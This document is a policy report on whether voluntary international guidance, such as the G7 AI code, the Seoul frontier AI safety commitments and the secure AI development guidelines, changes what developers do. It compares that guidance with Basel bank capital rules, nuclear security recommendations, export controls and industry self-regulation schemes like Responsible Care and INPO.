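# When Voluntary International Guidance Changes How Frontier AI Developers Behave

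## What is voluntary multilateral guidance, and what counts as a change in behaviour?

Voluntary multilateral guidance is technical advice that several governments agree on or endorse without making it law. Governments have used it for decades for bank capital, the protection of nuclear material and exports of military technology. Since 2023 they have also used it for artificial intelligence. Security agencies have published joint guidelines on building AI systems securely, the G7 group of large advanced economies has issued a code of conduct, and AI companies have signed safety commitments at a summit hosted by two governments. None of these texts is binding. It is hard to tell so soon whether they change what AI developers do, but the older regimes have a much longer record to learn from.

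### What the terms mean

*Guidance* is a technical text that several states or their agencies agree on or endorse, and that creates no legal duty by itself. It is a form of *soft law*, meaning rules that states write down and agree on but do not make legally binding. Some lawyers, such as Prosper Weil, hold that such rules are not law. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, place them on a spectrum between binding treaties and purely political positions. They argue that soft law matters because even a promise without legal force creates expectations about future conduct. One of their examples is the Basel accord on bank capital. Another is SALT II, which shows that soft law has no sharp boundary. The United States signed this nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979 but never ratified it. The Reagan administration disavowed any legal obligation, yet both sides kept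 to its limits for several years.

A treaty differs from guidance mainly in the consequences of a breach. Guzman and Meyer argue that a state loses more by breaking hard law than by departing from soft law. These losses come from damage to its reputation and retaliation by other states.

For a technical standard with certification, a standards body writes requirements precise enough for an auditor to test, the auditor examines a firm, and the firm gets a certificate to show its customers. Guidance usually involves no auditor or certificate. A document's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. The Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors, calls its main texts "standards" although nobody certifies banks against them.

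Companies also write policies for themselves. In AI the important kind is the *frontier safety framework*, a company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The company can rewrite it alone. A framework may be a response to guidance, but it may also predate the guidance, which complicates the analysis later in this report.

*Endorsement* is the act by which a state, agency or company puts its name to guidance. It does not by itself commit the endorser to any check, and its weight varies a great deal. The Basel Committee's decisions "do not have legal force" under its charter (Basel Committee, 2018), but its members go far beyond signing, because they commit to apply its standards at home by a set date and to undergo reviews of how they have done so. The G7 leaders did no more than "welcome" their AI code in a statement (govinfo,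 2023).

### Three texts on AI

The G7 published the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct on 30 October 2023. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, and companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse it. The actions include testing systems before release, reporting publicly on their capabilities and limits, and protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model (whoever copies them has the model). In the full text, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), in the policy archive AGORA, the G7 governments call the code voluntary guidance and ask organisations to follow it while governments work out more lasting rules. The code encourages organisations to help develop technical standards but does not set any itself. Since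 February 2025, organisations have been able to describe their own practices through the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a monitoring scheme run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

The Guidelines for Secure AI System Development appeared on 27 November 2023, four weeks after the G7 code. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in partnership with industry. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, according to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. These countries include the whole G7, Israel, Singapore, Chile and Nigeria, but not China. CISA's figure of 23 counts agencies rather than countries (the United States had three). The guidelines are mainly for providers of AI systems of every kind, including firms that build on another company's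 model. *Frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are a small part of that audience.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are addressed only to frontier developers. Britain and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, with 16 companies as signatories. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined by February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, with thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop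 or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments are a borderline case of guidance because the companies made the promises themselves. They count because two governments convened the companies, worked on the text with them and put their authority behind it.

### Three older regimes

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets minimum standards for bank regulation, above all for the capital that banks must hold against losses. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations* by KNF, Poland's financial regulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes INFCIRC/225, a set of recommendations on guarding nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage. The fifth revision dates from 2011, and the agency has begun work on the next, according to *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing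 Security Landscape* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit. In the export-control groups, supplier states agree on lists of sensitive goods, which each member then controls under its own law. One of these groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. It dates from December 1995 and has 42 participating states, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

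### From the text to daily practice

Voluntary multilateral guidance goes through several steps before it affects anything in a bank, a power station or a data centre. States or their agencies agree the text, and governments endorse it. A legislature or regulator may then write it into national law, regulation or licence conditions, known as *domestic transposition*. Companies draw up policies to meet the national rule. Finally, staff may or may not follow those policies in their daily work.

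The nuclear recommendations in INFCIRC/225, for example, are not binding on their own. But a US regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Physical security standards*, incorporates them by reference and requires countries that receive American nuclear exports to protect those exports to a standard at least comparable to the recommendations. The recipient government must give a written assurance, which US regulators weigh alongside information from country visits and other sources. According to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, some bilateral agreements have the same effect because they name INFCIRC/225 as the standard for the material supplied under them. A government that wants the material therefore has a strong reason to follow recommendations that it could legally ignore.

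The other two regimes rely on transposition just as heavily. The Basel Committee expects members to put its standards into their own legal frameworks. The WTO describes Wassenaar decisions as politically binding, but Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that a new entry on a control list has no legal effect until a participating state puts it into national law.

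All three older regimes are addressed to states, which then bind the firms. Much AI guidance skips the state. The G7 code and the Seoul commitments are addressed directly to companies, and the 2023 Guidelines to anyone who provides an AI system. In the Seoul text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also in AGORA, governments advise on thresholds and receive information too sensitive to publish, but the text gives them no power to fine a company or refuse it a licence.

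When companies adopt guidance directly, no parliament has to act, so they can change their practices within weeks. The process also has fewer places to stall, whereas a government can endorse a text and never legislate, or legislate and never inspect. But no one has the authority to make companies comply. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law.

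### Compliance is not the same as change

Even if every signatory follows a text's recommendations, the text may not have changed their behaviour, because they may have been doing those things already.

*Behaviour change* is a difference in practice that would not have occurred without the guidance. Compliance is only a match between conduct and text, and either can occur without the other. A bank that already holds 10 per cent capital complies with a new 8 per cent rule without changing its behaviour, while a bank that raises its capital from 3 per cent to 7 because of the rule has changed a great deal but is still in breach. *Compliance on paper* means that a country's rules or a company's statements match the guidance, whatever happens in practice.

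*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) is the classic statement of the problem. Downs and colleagues were replying to the "managerial school", a group of scholars who had found that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement and concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. They accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds as few in a district that has slashed rehearsals as in one that has not. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that orchestras that rehearse less choose easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

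The board member needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose *depth*, the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a simple model to show why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two states each have a tariff of 100 per cent and agree to cut it. Each would gain by cheating while the other keeps its word, and as the cuts get deeper this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The only deterrent is the threat that the other side will suspend its own cuts. A 5 per cent reduction needs a threatened suspension of two periods, and even the threat of permanent suspension can sustain a reduction of no more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much states value the future. High compliance without enforcement may therefore mean only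 that an agreement requires little change.

The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues mostly fits their argument. Compliance with the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals looks impressive, but most of the cuts in emissions came before its ratification. SALT II allowed both sides' nuclear arsenals to keep growing. Trade agreements became more demanding over time, and the means of punishing violations grew stronger too. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit less well. START cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent with no enforcement provisions. They answer that the cuts may be less deep than they look, because the baseline is the behaviour of a Soviet political system that had ceased to exist. That may well be right, but the whole approach has the weakness that depth depends on a guess about what states would have done without the treaty. Nobody can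 observe this, and Downs and colleagues admit that their own estimates of it are crude.

They were writing about treaties, but the worry is greater for voluntary texts, which have even less enforcement. Industry helped write the 2023 Guidelines. The British announcement of the Seoul commitments asked companies to publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already". In the same release, an OpenAI executive compared the commitments to a framework the company had adopted the year before, so that part of the promise required little further effort from OpenAI.

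A shallow text can still do some good by bringing laggards up to the level of the leaders, which is a change in behaviour even if the leaders do nothing new. Guzman and Meyer point out that an agreed reference point is enough when everyone wants to do things the same way and only needs to know which way.

### Telling the two apart

No single test settles whether guidance caused a change, but four kinds of evidence help.

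One is timing, meaning what the party was doing before the text and when its practice changed. Downs and colleagues suggest two baselines, the state of affairs at signing and the trend of the preceding years carried forward. Companies began to publish frontier safety policies in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so the Seoul commitments, made eight months later, cannot have caused the earliest ones. A first framework from a company that had none before Seoul is better evidence, but it is not proof, because companies may act early on a rule they expect, and other events may push them the same way at the same time.

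Comparing signatories with non-signatories partly controls for outside events, since both groups experience them. But signatories select themselves, so the two groups may already differ. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states comply with an article of the International Monetary Fund's treaty because the commitment compels them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both, selecting willing states and then holding them to their commitments. The comparison can also be biased in the other direction, because outsiders sometimes copy the guidance. Israel is not a Wassenaar participant, yet its export law refers to the Wassenaar lists. Such copying shrinks the gap between members and outsiders, which makes the guidance look less effective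 than it is.

Steps that require a large sacrifice are the closest thing to a visible sign that a change in behaviour is deep. Publishing a document takes little effort, but a company that holds back a finished model gives up revenue and is probably not doing it for show. Even a large sacrifice, however, is weak evidence of what caused the change. After an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 nuclear reactor in 2014, Belgium tightened its defences considerably and extended rules against letting one person work alone. IAEA recommendations were in place at the time, but the sabotage is the obvious reason for the change.

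That leaves outside inspection, which avoids relying on a party's own account of its conduct. Under the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, one Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than announced, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Inspectors can establish that a practice is real, but not why it began. Since 1996 the IAEA has sent more than 100 expert missions, at the invitation of governments, to review how states protect their nuclear sites. The Seoul signatories promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking them.

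## Why would anyone follow a standard that does not bind them?

A company's reason for following guidance it could legally ignore affects how long it will comply. A company that wants a common method will keep to it even when nobody is checking, while one that fears a regulator may stop once the fear passes.

Governments often choose non-binding agreements deliberately. According to *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001), financial markets change faster than states can negotiate and ratify treaties, so small groups of regulators work out narrow, non-binding ones instead.

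### The possible reasons

People sometimes follow a voluntary standard because they need a shared way of doing something. When the carmaker Daimler-Benz wanted to list its shares in New York, it had to restate its accounts under American rules, which turned its 1993 profit of 615 million marks into a loss of 1.8 billion. Investors can't easily compare companies that use such different rules, so most companies gain from common rules, almost regardless of which rules they are. If coordination is the motive, adoption should speed up as more parties join, and hardly anyone should leave, even without inspections.

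A firm may also follow guidance because the experts who wrote it describe a safeguard the firm would have wanted anyway, had it known about it. If firms learn this way, those furthest behind should improve most, since they have the most to learn. But no firm will adopt a practice for this reason if it costs more than it returns.

A firm may follow guidance at a net cost to protect its reputation. But reputation depends on what outsiders can see, so well-known firms are likely to follow guidance more closely than obscure ones, and firms are likely to pay more attention to their published policies than to their daily practice. Customers and investors add pressure when they refuse to deal with firms that fall short. When the German conglomerate Veba adopted American accounting rules in 1996, its chief executive explained that companies in a global capital market all have to follow the same rules.

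Firms also follow voluntary standards because they fear the courts or new laws. After an accident, a firm that followed a common code can argue more easily that it was not negligent. A code may also persuade a government that it doesn't need to legislate. Jennifer Nash, who studied the codes of American trade associations, observed that such codes arise in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe. If fear is the motive, firms should adopt codes after scandals or threats of legislation, and they may do only enough to keep the government from acting.

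The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gives the example of American electric utilities, which opposed regulation of coal ash and relied on a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Shaffer and Pollack argue more generally in *Hard v. Soft Law* that binding and non-binding international rules often work against each other, whereas most scholars treat them as alternatives or complements.

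Lastly, a powerful state may push weaker ones to comply. In that case adoption is likely to be slow and grudging, and the powerful state will probably need a way to check on the others.

### When markets are enough

Simmons studied four kinds of financial rule to find out which of these forces spreads them from one country to another. She starts from the dominance of the United States, and to a lesser extent Britain, in world finance. American regulators set rules for domestic reasons and rarely reverse them just because other countries have different rules. Whether and how a rule then spreads depends on whether other countries gain by copying it and whether their refusal would harm the United States.

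| Rule | Do other countries gain by copying? | Does refusal harm the dominant country? | How the rule spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Yes, their banks look safer | Yes, bank failures can spread | Mainly through markets, with technical help |
| Money laundering | No, secrecy attracts deposits | Yes, it helps criminals | Through political pressure |
| Accounts for share listings | Yes, their firms can raise money abroad | Little | Through markets |
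| Sharing information on securities fraud | No, regulators guard confidential data | Little | Through bilateral agreements |

Money laundering shows how states respond when market incentives discourage strict rules. In 1986 the United States was the only country that treated it as a crime. Other countries risked losing deposits if they tightened their rules, and bankers in Liechtenstein saw even a mild duty to report suspicious activity as a threat to their competitiveness. Congress first tried to act alone, with a 1988 law that allowed the president to shut foreign banks out of the American clearing system if they would not agree to record large cash deposits. The law had little effect, partly because the US Treasury opposed the idea and Americans feared retaliation against their own banks.

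In 1989 the OECD countries created the Financial Action Task Force, which issued forty recommendations the following year and could enforce them only through peer pressure. A team of experts examines each member's laws, and the full membership assesses the result. Sanctions range from a letter to expulsion. The task force also urges financial institutions to avoid badly regulated countries, whether or not they are members. Turkey, for several years the only member without a money-laundering offence, changed its laws under this pressure. But few countries copied the American practice of reporting every cash transaction above $10,000, and much of Asia still had no money-laundering offence when Simmons was writing.

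Simmons chose her cases to illustrate the framework, so they do not test it independently. She admits that information sharing fits the framework poorly. She had expected little harmonisation there, but American regulators had more than ninety bilateral agreements by the end of 1997. She also counts the rules that countries adopted but leaves open how well they carried them out.

### The adoption condition

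Most of these motives fit into a rule of thumb, the *adoption condition*. A party follows guidance when

b + pL ≥ c

Here c is the cost of following the guidance, b is the benefit the party gets from the practice itself, p is the chance that someone notices a departure, and L is the loss that follows if they do.

Suppose a safeguard costs a firm 10 and returns 4. The firm gains by adopting it only if the expected loss from going without it, pL, is more than 6. If the firm has a 50 per cent chance of being caught without the safeguard, the loss when caught must be more than 12. If the chance is 10 per cent, the loss must be more than 60. A penalty large enough to persuade a firm that is likely to be caught may therefore not persuade one that can hide what it does.

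Now suppose the chance is 10 per cent and the loss is 20. The expected loss is only 2, so the firm does without the safeguard. Three changes could alter its decision:

- Peer review raises p. If reviewers increase the chance of detection to 40 per cent, the expected loss rises to 8, which is more than enough.
- Market access linkage raises L. If the firm would also lose contracts, and the total loss comes to 60, the expected loss reaches 6 even though detection is no more likely than before.
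- Domestic transposition can raise both, because a regulator can send inspectors and impose fines. A 20 per cent chance of losing 30 also gives 6. A law without inspectors or penalties may change neither.

States can also make departures from the guidance easier to spot by writing it precisely and letting outside experts judge who has met it. Guzman (2003) similarly argues that treaty form, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring all increase what a state loses by violating an agreement with other states.

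When b alone covers c, the firm complies without any change in behaviour, unless it learned of the benefit from the guidance.

In pure coordination, the benefit b depends on how many others follow. Suppose that adopting a common method costs 10 and that its benefit is 20 times the share of other firms using it. When 30 per cent use it, the benefit is 6 and a newcomer would lose by joining. At 50 per cent the newcomer breaks even, and at 80 per cent it gains 6, so nobody has to inspect firms to make them follow. The difficulty is reaching half, and an endorsement by many governments can help by leading each firm to expect the others to join. The firm with the costly safeguard, however, saves money by quietly skipping it no matter how many others install it, so it is risky to generalise from one successful standard to another. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott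 2000) argues more broadly that standards both coordinate behaviour and limit it, and that different problems call for different arrangements.

Many international bargains combine the two. A state may accept a limit on its weapons only if enough others do the same. In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow describes each state as having a threshold, a level of compliance by others below which it will cheat. Monitoring then deters each state from cheating and reassures it about the others. But monitoring can also backfire, because discovering many violations encourages more. Kaplow found support for this pattern in the record of violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime.

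The adoption condition is a simplification. A firm is not a single rational decision-maker, and nobody knows p or L precisely. A code may change what managers want as well as what they fear. The terms may also affect one another. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite evidence from private contracts that sanctions can crowd out voluntary cooperation, so a larger L might come with a smaller b. The condition is most useful for comparing schemes that differ in who checks compliance and what happens to firms that fail. Two American industries offer such a comparison.

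### Responsible Care

In 1984 a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its own version in October 1989. Americans had come to distrust the whole industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

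Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that a shared reputation gives firms a reason to act together but also tempts each of them to leave the work to others. Suppose 100 firms could each spend 10 on cleaner plants, and each firm's spending improved the industry's reputation by an amount worth 15, shared equally among them. If all of them paid, each would gain 15 for its 10, but a firm that paid alone would get back only 0.15.

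The association made the programme a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered procedures and left results to the firm. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but could decide by how much, and a drive to save office paper could count. Each firm assessed itself every year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for failing to meet the requirements.

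King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used the emissions reports that American plants filed with the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they estimated was normal for its size and sector. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, which together owned about a third of the plants.

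Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, which fits the reputation motive. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler comparison, but that gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a stricter method that relies here on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully point to large reductions, but only non-members began improving faster after 1990.

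The study measures emissions but not accidents or injuries, and its models explain little of the variation between firms. If members reported their emissions more carefully, they would have looked dirtier than they were. The commission on the oil spill viewed the programme more favourably and credited executives of leading firms with pressing laggards at industry meetings. King and Lenox looked for an effect of such pressure on emissions and found none. An earlier study for an Australian research council, Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, also identified collective-action problems in the programme.

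The industry later changed the scheme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. King later concluded in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

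### INPO

American nuclear operators also shared a reputation, so an accident at one plant threatened them all. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they built a much tougher system by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects its members. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over one hundred interviews to describe the industry's dreadful safety practices before the accident and INPO's part in changing them.

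INPO inspects each plant every two years. About 20 people, including staff on loan from other utilities, spend two weeks at the site and grade it from 1 to 5. Once a year, INPO's president privately shows all the grades to the utilities' chief executives, of whom there were 26 when the oil spill commission reported. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain the grade on the spot, and a 5 triggers a shutdown.

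The public never sees the grades, but the industry's mutual insurer does, and it charges well-run plants less. INPO also tells the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, about serious problems at particular plants. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the institute had never needed to suspend a member, though suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance. In the adoption condition, p is high because inspectors visit every plant, and L includes higher premiums and possible closure. Secrecy does not weaken the system much, because those who see the grades can impose the loss.

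The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much depended on the regulator, because peer review found the trouble early but it took a legal order to close the plant. INPO evaluated the plant in December 1984, and its inspectors reported pervasive problems. Employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters, but the problems continued. On 31 March 1987, the regulator ordered the plant to shut because it no longer had reasonable assurance of safe operation, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

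The nuclear industry's record did improve. INPO reports that the typical plant ran at 63 per cent of capacity in the early 1980s, against a median above 91 per cent in 2007. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from six a year at a typical plant to none at most plants. But every American operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare, and the regulator was inspecting the same plants throughout. King and Lenox note that the nuclear industry also had advantages the chemical industry lacked: fewer companies, less competition, and what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

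Some critics of INPO object that the industry pays for its own inspector. Lochbaum (2008) argues that because INPO's standards are stricter than the law, any plant that falls below the legal minimum must have fallen below INPO's standards first. His examples include the Davis-Besse plant, which had a near miss and then closed for more than a year. These cases show that INPO sometimes failed to correct a plant's decline in time, but not how many other declines it stopped.

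## Did the Basel standards change how banks behave?

The effect of the Basel standards is easier to study than INPO's because banks have publicly reported their capital for decades. Capital rose after the Basel Committee set a minimum, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise the standard caused and how much safer it made the banks.

### The 1988 accord

A bank pays for its loans mostly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which is mainly its shareholders' money. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive more bad loans. But capital is expensive. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, imagines two banks that each hold $100 of assets, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If shareholders in both want a 50 per cent return, the first bank has to earn $2.50 on its assets and the second only $1.25, so the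 second can charge its customers less. A regulator who requires more capital therefore makes a country's banks safer but less able to compete with foreign ones. Governments had often responded by loosening their rules.

The Basel accord was a way for the main banking countries to raise their capital requirements together. It set a minimum for internationally active banks of 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. According to *International Banking*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, banks had to reach 7.25 per cent by the end of 1990 and the full 8 per cent by the end of 1992.

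To find its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies the value of each asset by a percentage that reflects its riskiness and adds up the results. Bonds of governments in OECD countries had a weight of zero, loans to banks in those countries 20 per cent, mortgages 50 per cent, and ordinary corporate loans 100 per cent. Suppose a bank has 100 of corporate loans, 50 of mortgages and 40 of OECD government bonds. Its risk-weighted assets are 100 + 25 + 0 = 125. If its capital is 10, its ratio is 10/125, or 8 per cent.

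### From London and New York to Basel

The accord grew out of American banks' lending to Latin America. By the early 1980s the nine largest US commercial banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil the equivalent of 140 per cent of their capital, and these countries then could not pay. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, Congress agreed to put $8.4 billion into the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to help them service their debts, but wanted stricter capital rules for American banks in return. The banks objected that this would put them at a disadvantage against foreign banks, especially Japanese ones, so Congress tied the stricter rules to an international agreement.

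American regulators published a draft risk-based rule in January 1986. Most commenters liked it in principle, but many objected that foreign banks without a similar rule could undercut them, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (1987). The regulators put the draft aside and spent the autumn writing a joint one with the Bank of England, which already weighted assets by risk and was revising its own system. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) announced the joint draft on 8 January.

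No other country had taken part. The Spectator (1987) reported that Britain's European partners were cross when they heard. But a large international bank could hardly do without New York and London, and the implied threat was that supervisors in both cities could now apply a common rule to foreign banks. By some accounts, Simmons writes, Japan, Germany and France accepted the Anglo-American framework with minor changes because they worried that their banks would otherwise fall short of the standards in the two main financial centres.

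Talks with Japan had started in late 1986, and the main difficulty was the definition of capital. Japanese banks owned shares worth far more than they had paid for them. Japan's guidelines let them count 70 per cent of these unrealised gains as capital, while the American and British rules counted none. In April 1987 the Basel Committee took up the Anglo-American text. It published a draft for all its members on 10 December and finalised it the next year. Ordinary shareholders' money was the only kind of capital that every supervisor on the Committee accepted, and it became the core of a first tier. A second tier covered other things that individual countries counted, including 45 per cent of unrealised gains on shares.

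Because of the compromise, when Japanese share prices began to fall in 1990, the banks lost part of their capital just when they needed it.

### Cooperation or coercion?

Kapstein sees the accord as successful cooperation. New financial products had made it hard for any one country to supervise global banks, regulators had come to a shared understanding of the risks, and the United States and Britain led the others to an agreement. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American policymakers used the accord to solve a domestic political problem at Japan's expense. On their account, the accord offered no joint gains and was meant to move income from Japanese banks to American ones. Agreement came only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to remove the option of keeping the status quo.

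The main question is what the other countries would have chosen if nobody had proposed a common rule. A government can be better off signing than refusing and still be worse off than if no rule had been proposed. Simmons takes a similar view of financial rules in general, arguing that once the dominant financial centre has changed its rules, smaller centres adjust to avoid something worse.

The evidence on motive favours Oatley and Nabors. The American regulators went to London after their own banks had complained about foreign competition, and Congress had made stricter rules conditional on an international deal. But the regulators also had reason to worry about safety. At the ten largest American banks, standby letters of credit (promises to pay if a customer does not) grew from 7.6 per cent of total assets at the end of 1981 to 11.6 per cent in mid-1985, and the existing capital rules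 did not count them. France and Britain had introduced risk-based capital measures years before, so the United States was partly catching up. Japan also won a real concession on unrealised gains.

The evidence on whether the accord shifted business from Japanese banks to American ones is thin. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review of more than 130 research papers for the Basel Committee, found no persuasive evidence either way on whether the accord had evened out competition between banks.

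Both accounts assign a large role to American and British power. The accord was legally voluntary, but staying out would have been expensive for a country with international banks.

### Why countries outside the Committee adopted it

The accord spread far beyond the countries that wrote it. By Quillin's count, more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s, without an enforcement mechanism or a systematic political campaign to persuade them. A 1994 survey by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, covered 129 countries. All had some kind of capital requirement, and 92 per cent reported a risk-weighted approach like Basel's. Simmons, who cites these figures, acknowledges that they may be exaggerated.

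Simmons attributes the spread of the Basel standards mainly to banks' wish to look safe. Bernard Fraser, the governor of Australia's central bank, said in 1995 that once the big economies had adopted the rules, other countries' banks risked looking inferior without them. After the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia adopted the 8 per cent capital minimum even though recapitalising its banks to that level would cost an estimated 15 per cent of national income. The IMF was lending to the region and discussed the Basel standards with governments, so not all the pressure came from markets.

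*Compliance with International Soft Law*, a statistical study of 107 countries, finds that market forces partially explain which of them implemented the Basel accord. Democracies were consistently more likely to do so, and there is some evidence that corruption and divided government hindered implementation. Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, disputes the market explanation for South Korea and Taiwan, which were outside the Basel Committee and adopted the accord without being forced to.

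In *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (2017), Jones and Zeitz found that countries outside the Committee adopted the later, more complicated standards widely but selectively, often leaving out the most complex parts. An 8 per cent ratio is easy to announce and easy for a foreign bank to recognise, but rules that let banks use their own risk models need specialist supervisors, and many poorer countries have few.

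Adopting a rule is also easier than enforcing it, and outsiders may not learn when a government has adopted a rule without enforcing it. In *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?*, which covers financial codes in East Asia, Walter (2004) doubts that the international institutions had a strong interest in exposing how often governments failed to comply.

### What happened to bank capital

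The clearest evidence comes from the Committee's own members. Jackson and colleagues report that the average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at major banks in the G10, the group of rich countries that negotiated the accord, rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. The ratio rose in most countries, and it rose much more in those that had started near or below 8 per cent than in those where it had long been high.

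Banks responded to the Basel standards mostly by raising capital rather than lending less. Jackson and colleagues looked at 12 countries over eight years, counting each country in each year as one case. Banks increased their capital in 88 of the 96 cases, and in 70 they also increased their risk-weighted assets. The United States was an exception from 1989 to 1991, when its banks raised capital and cut risk-weighted assets. Many people blamed this for part of the economic slowdown of those years.

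None of this proves that the accord caused the rise. The average bank was already above the minimum in 1988, so the accord required nothing new of many banks. Investors may have demanded more capital anyway after the losses of the 1980s. The accord may also have helped them do so, since a common ratio made it easier to see which banks were weak. Jackson and colleagues say that these effects cannot easily be separated and the figures are not fully comparable across countries.

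Researchers have tried to get closer to an answer by asking whether banks behave differently when they are near the minimum. Most use a model in which a bank moves part of the way towards its preferred ratio in each period:

Y(t) − Y(t−1) = α(Y_D(t) − Y(t−1)) + u(t)

Here Y is the bank's capital ratio, Y_D is the ratio it wants, α is the speed at which it closes the gap, and u is a random error. If a bank has a ratio of 7 per cent, wants 9 and has an α of 0.5, it will on average gain one percentage point in the next period. Researchers cannot observe the ratio a bank wants, so they estimate it from the bank's finances and the state of the economy. They then test whether banks close to the regulatory minimum raise their ratios faster than other banks do.

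The Basel standards have generally changed how banks behave. Ediz, Michael and Perraudin followed 94 British banks from late 1989 to late 1995 and found that those under regulatory pressure raised their capital ratios by 0.44 percentage points a quarter more than adequately capitalised ones. Aggarwal and Jacques found that undercapitalised American banks in the early 1990s raised theirs by two to eight percentage points a year more than well-capitalised ones. Rime also found an effect in Switzerland, but it was very small.

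The American result shows how much national law can matter. A 1991 statute required US supervisors to take specific action whenever a bank's capital ratio fell below certain levels, so they could not be lenient with a weak bank. British and American supervisors also set individual banks' requirements above the Basel minimum.

Before 1981 the United States had no formal minimum for bank capital, and supervisors judged how much each bank ought to have. Peltzman, and later Dietrich and James, found that these judgments had no clear effect on what banks did. Mingo did find an effect, but Dietrich and James attributed it to limits on interest rates at the time. Informal advice from a regulator seems to have influenced banks much less than a published minimum with consequences attached.

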